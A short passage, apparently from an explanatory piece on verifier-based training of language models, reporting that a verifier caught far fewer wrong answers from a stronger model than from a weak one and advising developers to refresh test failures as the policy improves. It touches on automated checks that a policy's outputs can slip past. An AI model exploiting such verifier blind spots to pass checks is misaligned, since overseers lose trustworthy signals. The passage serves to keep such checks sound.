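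The developer also needs to replace the bad answers as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without a reference answer, caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. An edit that was safe at the first checkpoint may be unsafe by the last, so the developer should add recent failures from the policy itself and rerun the test.
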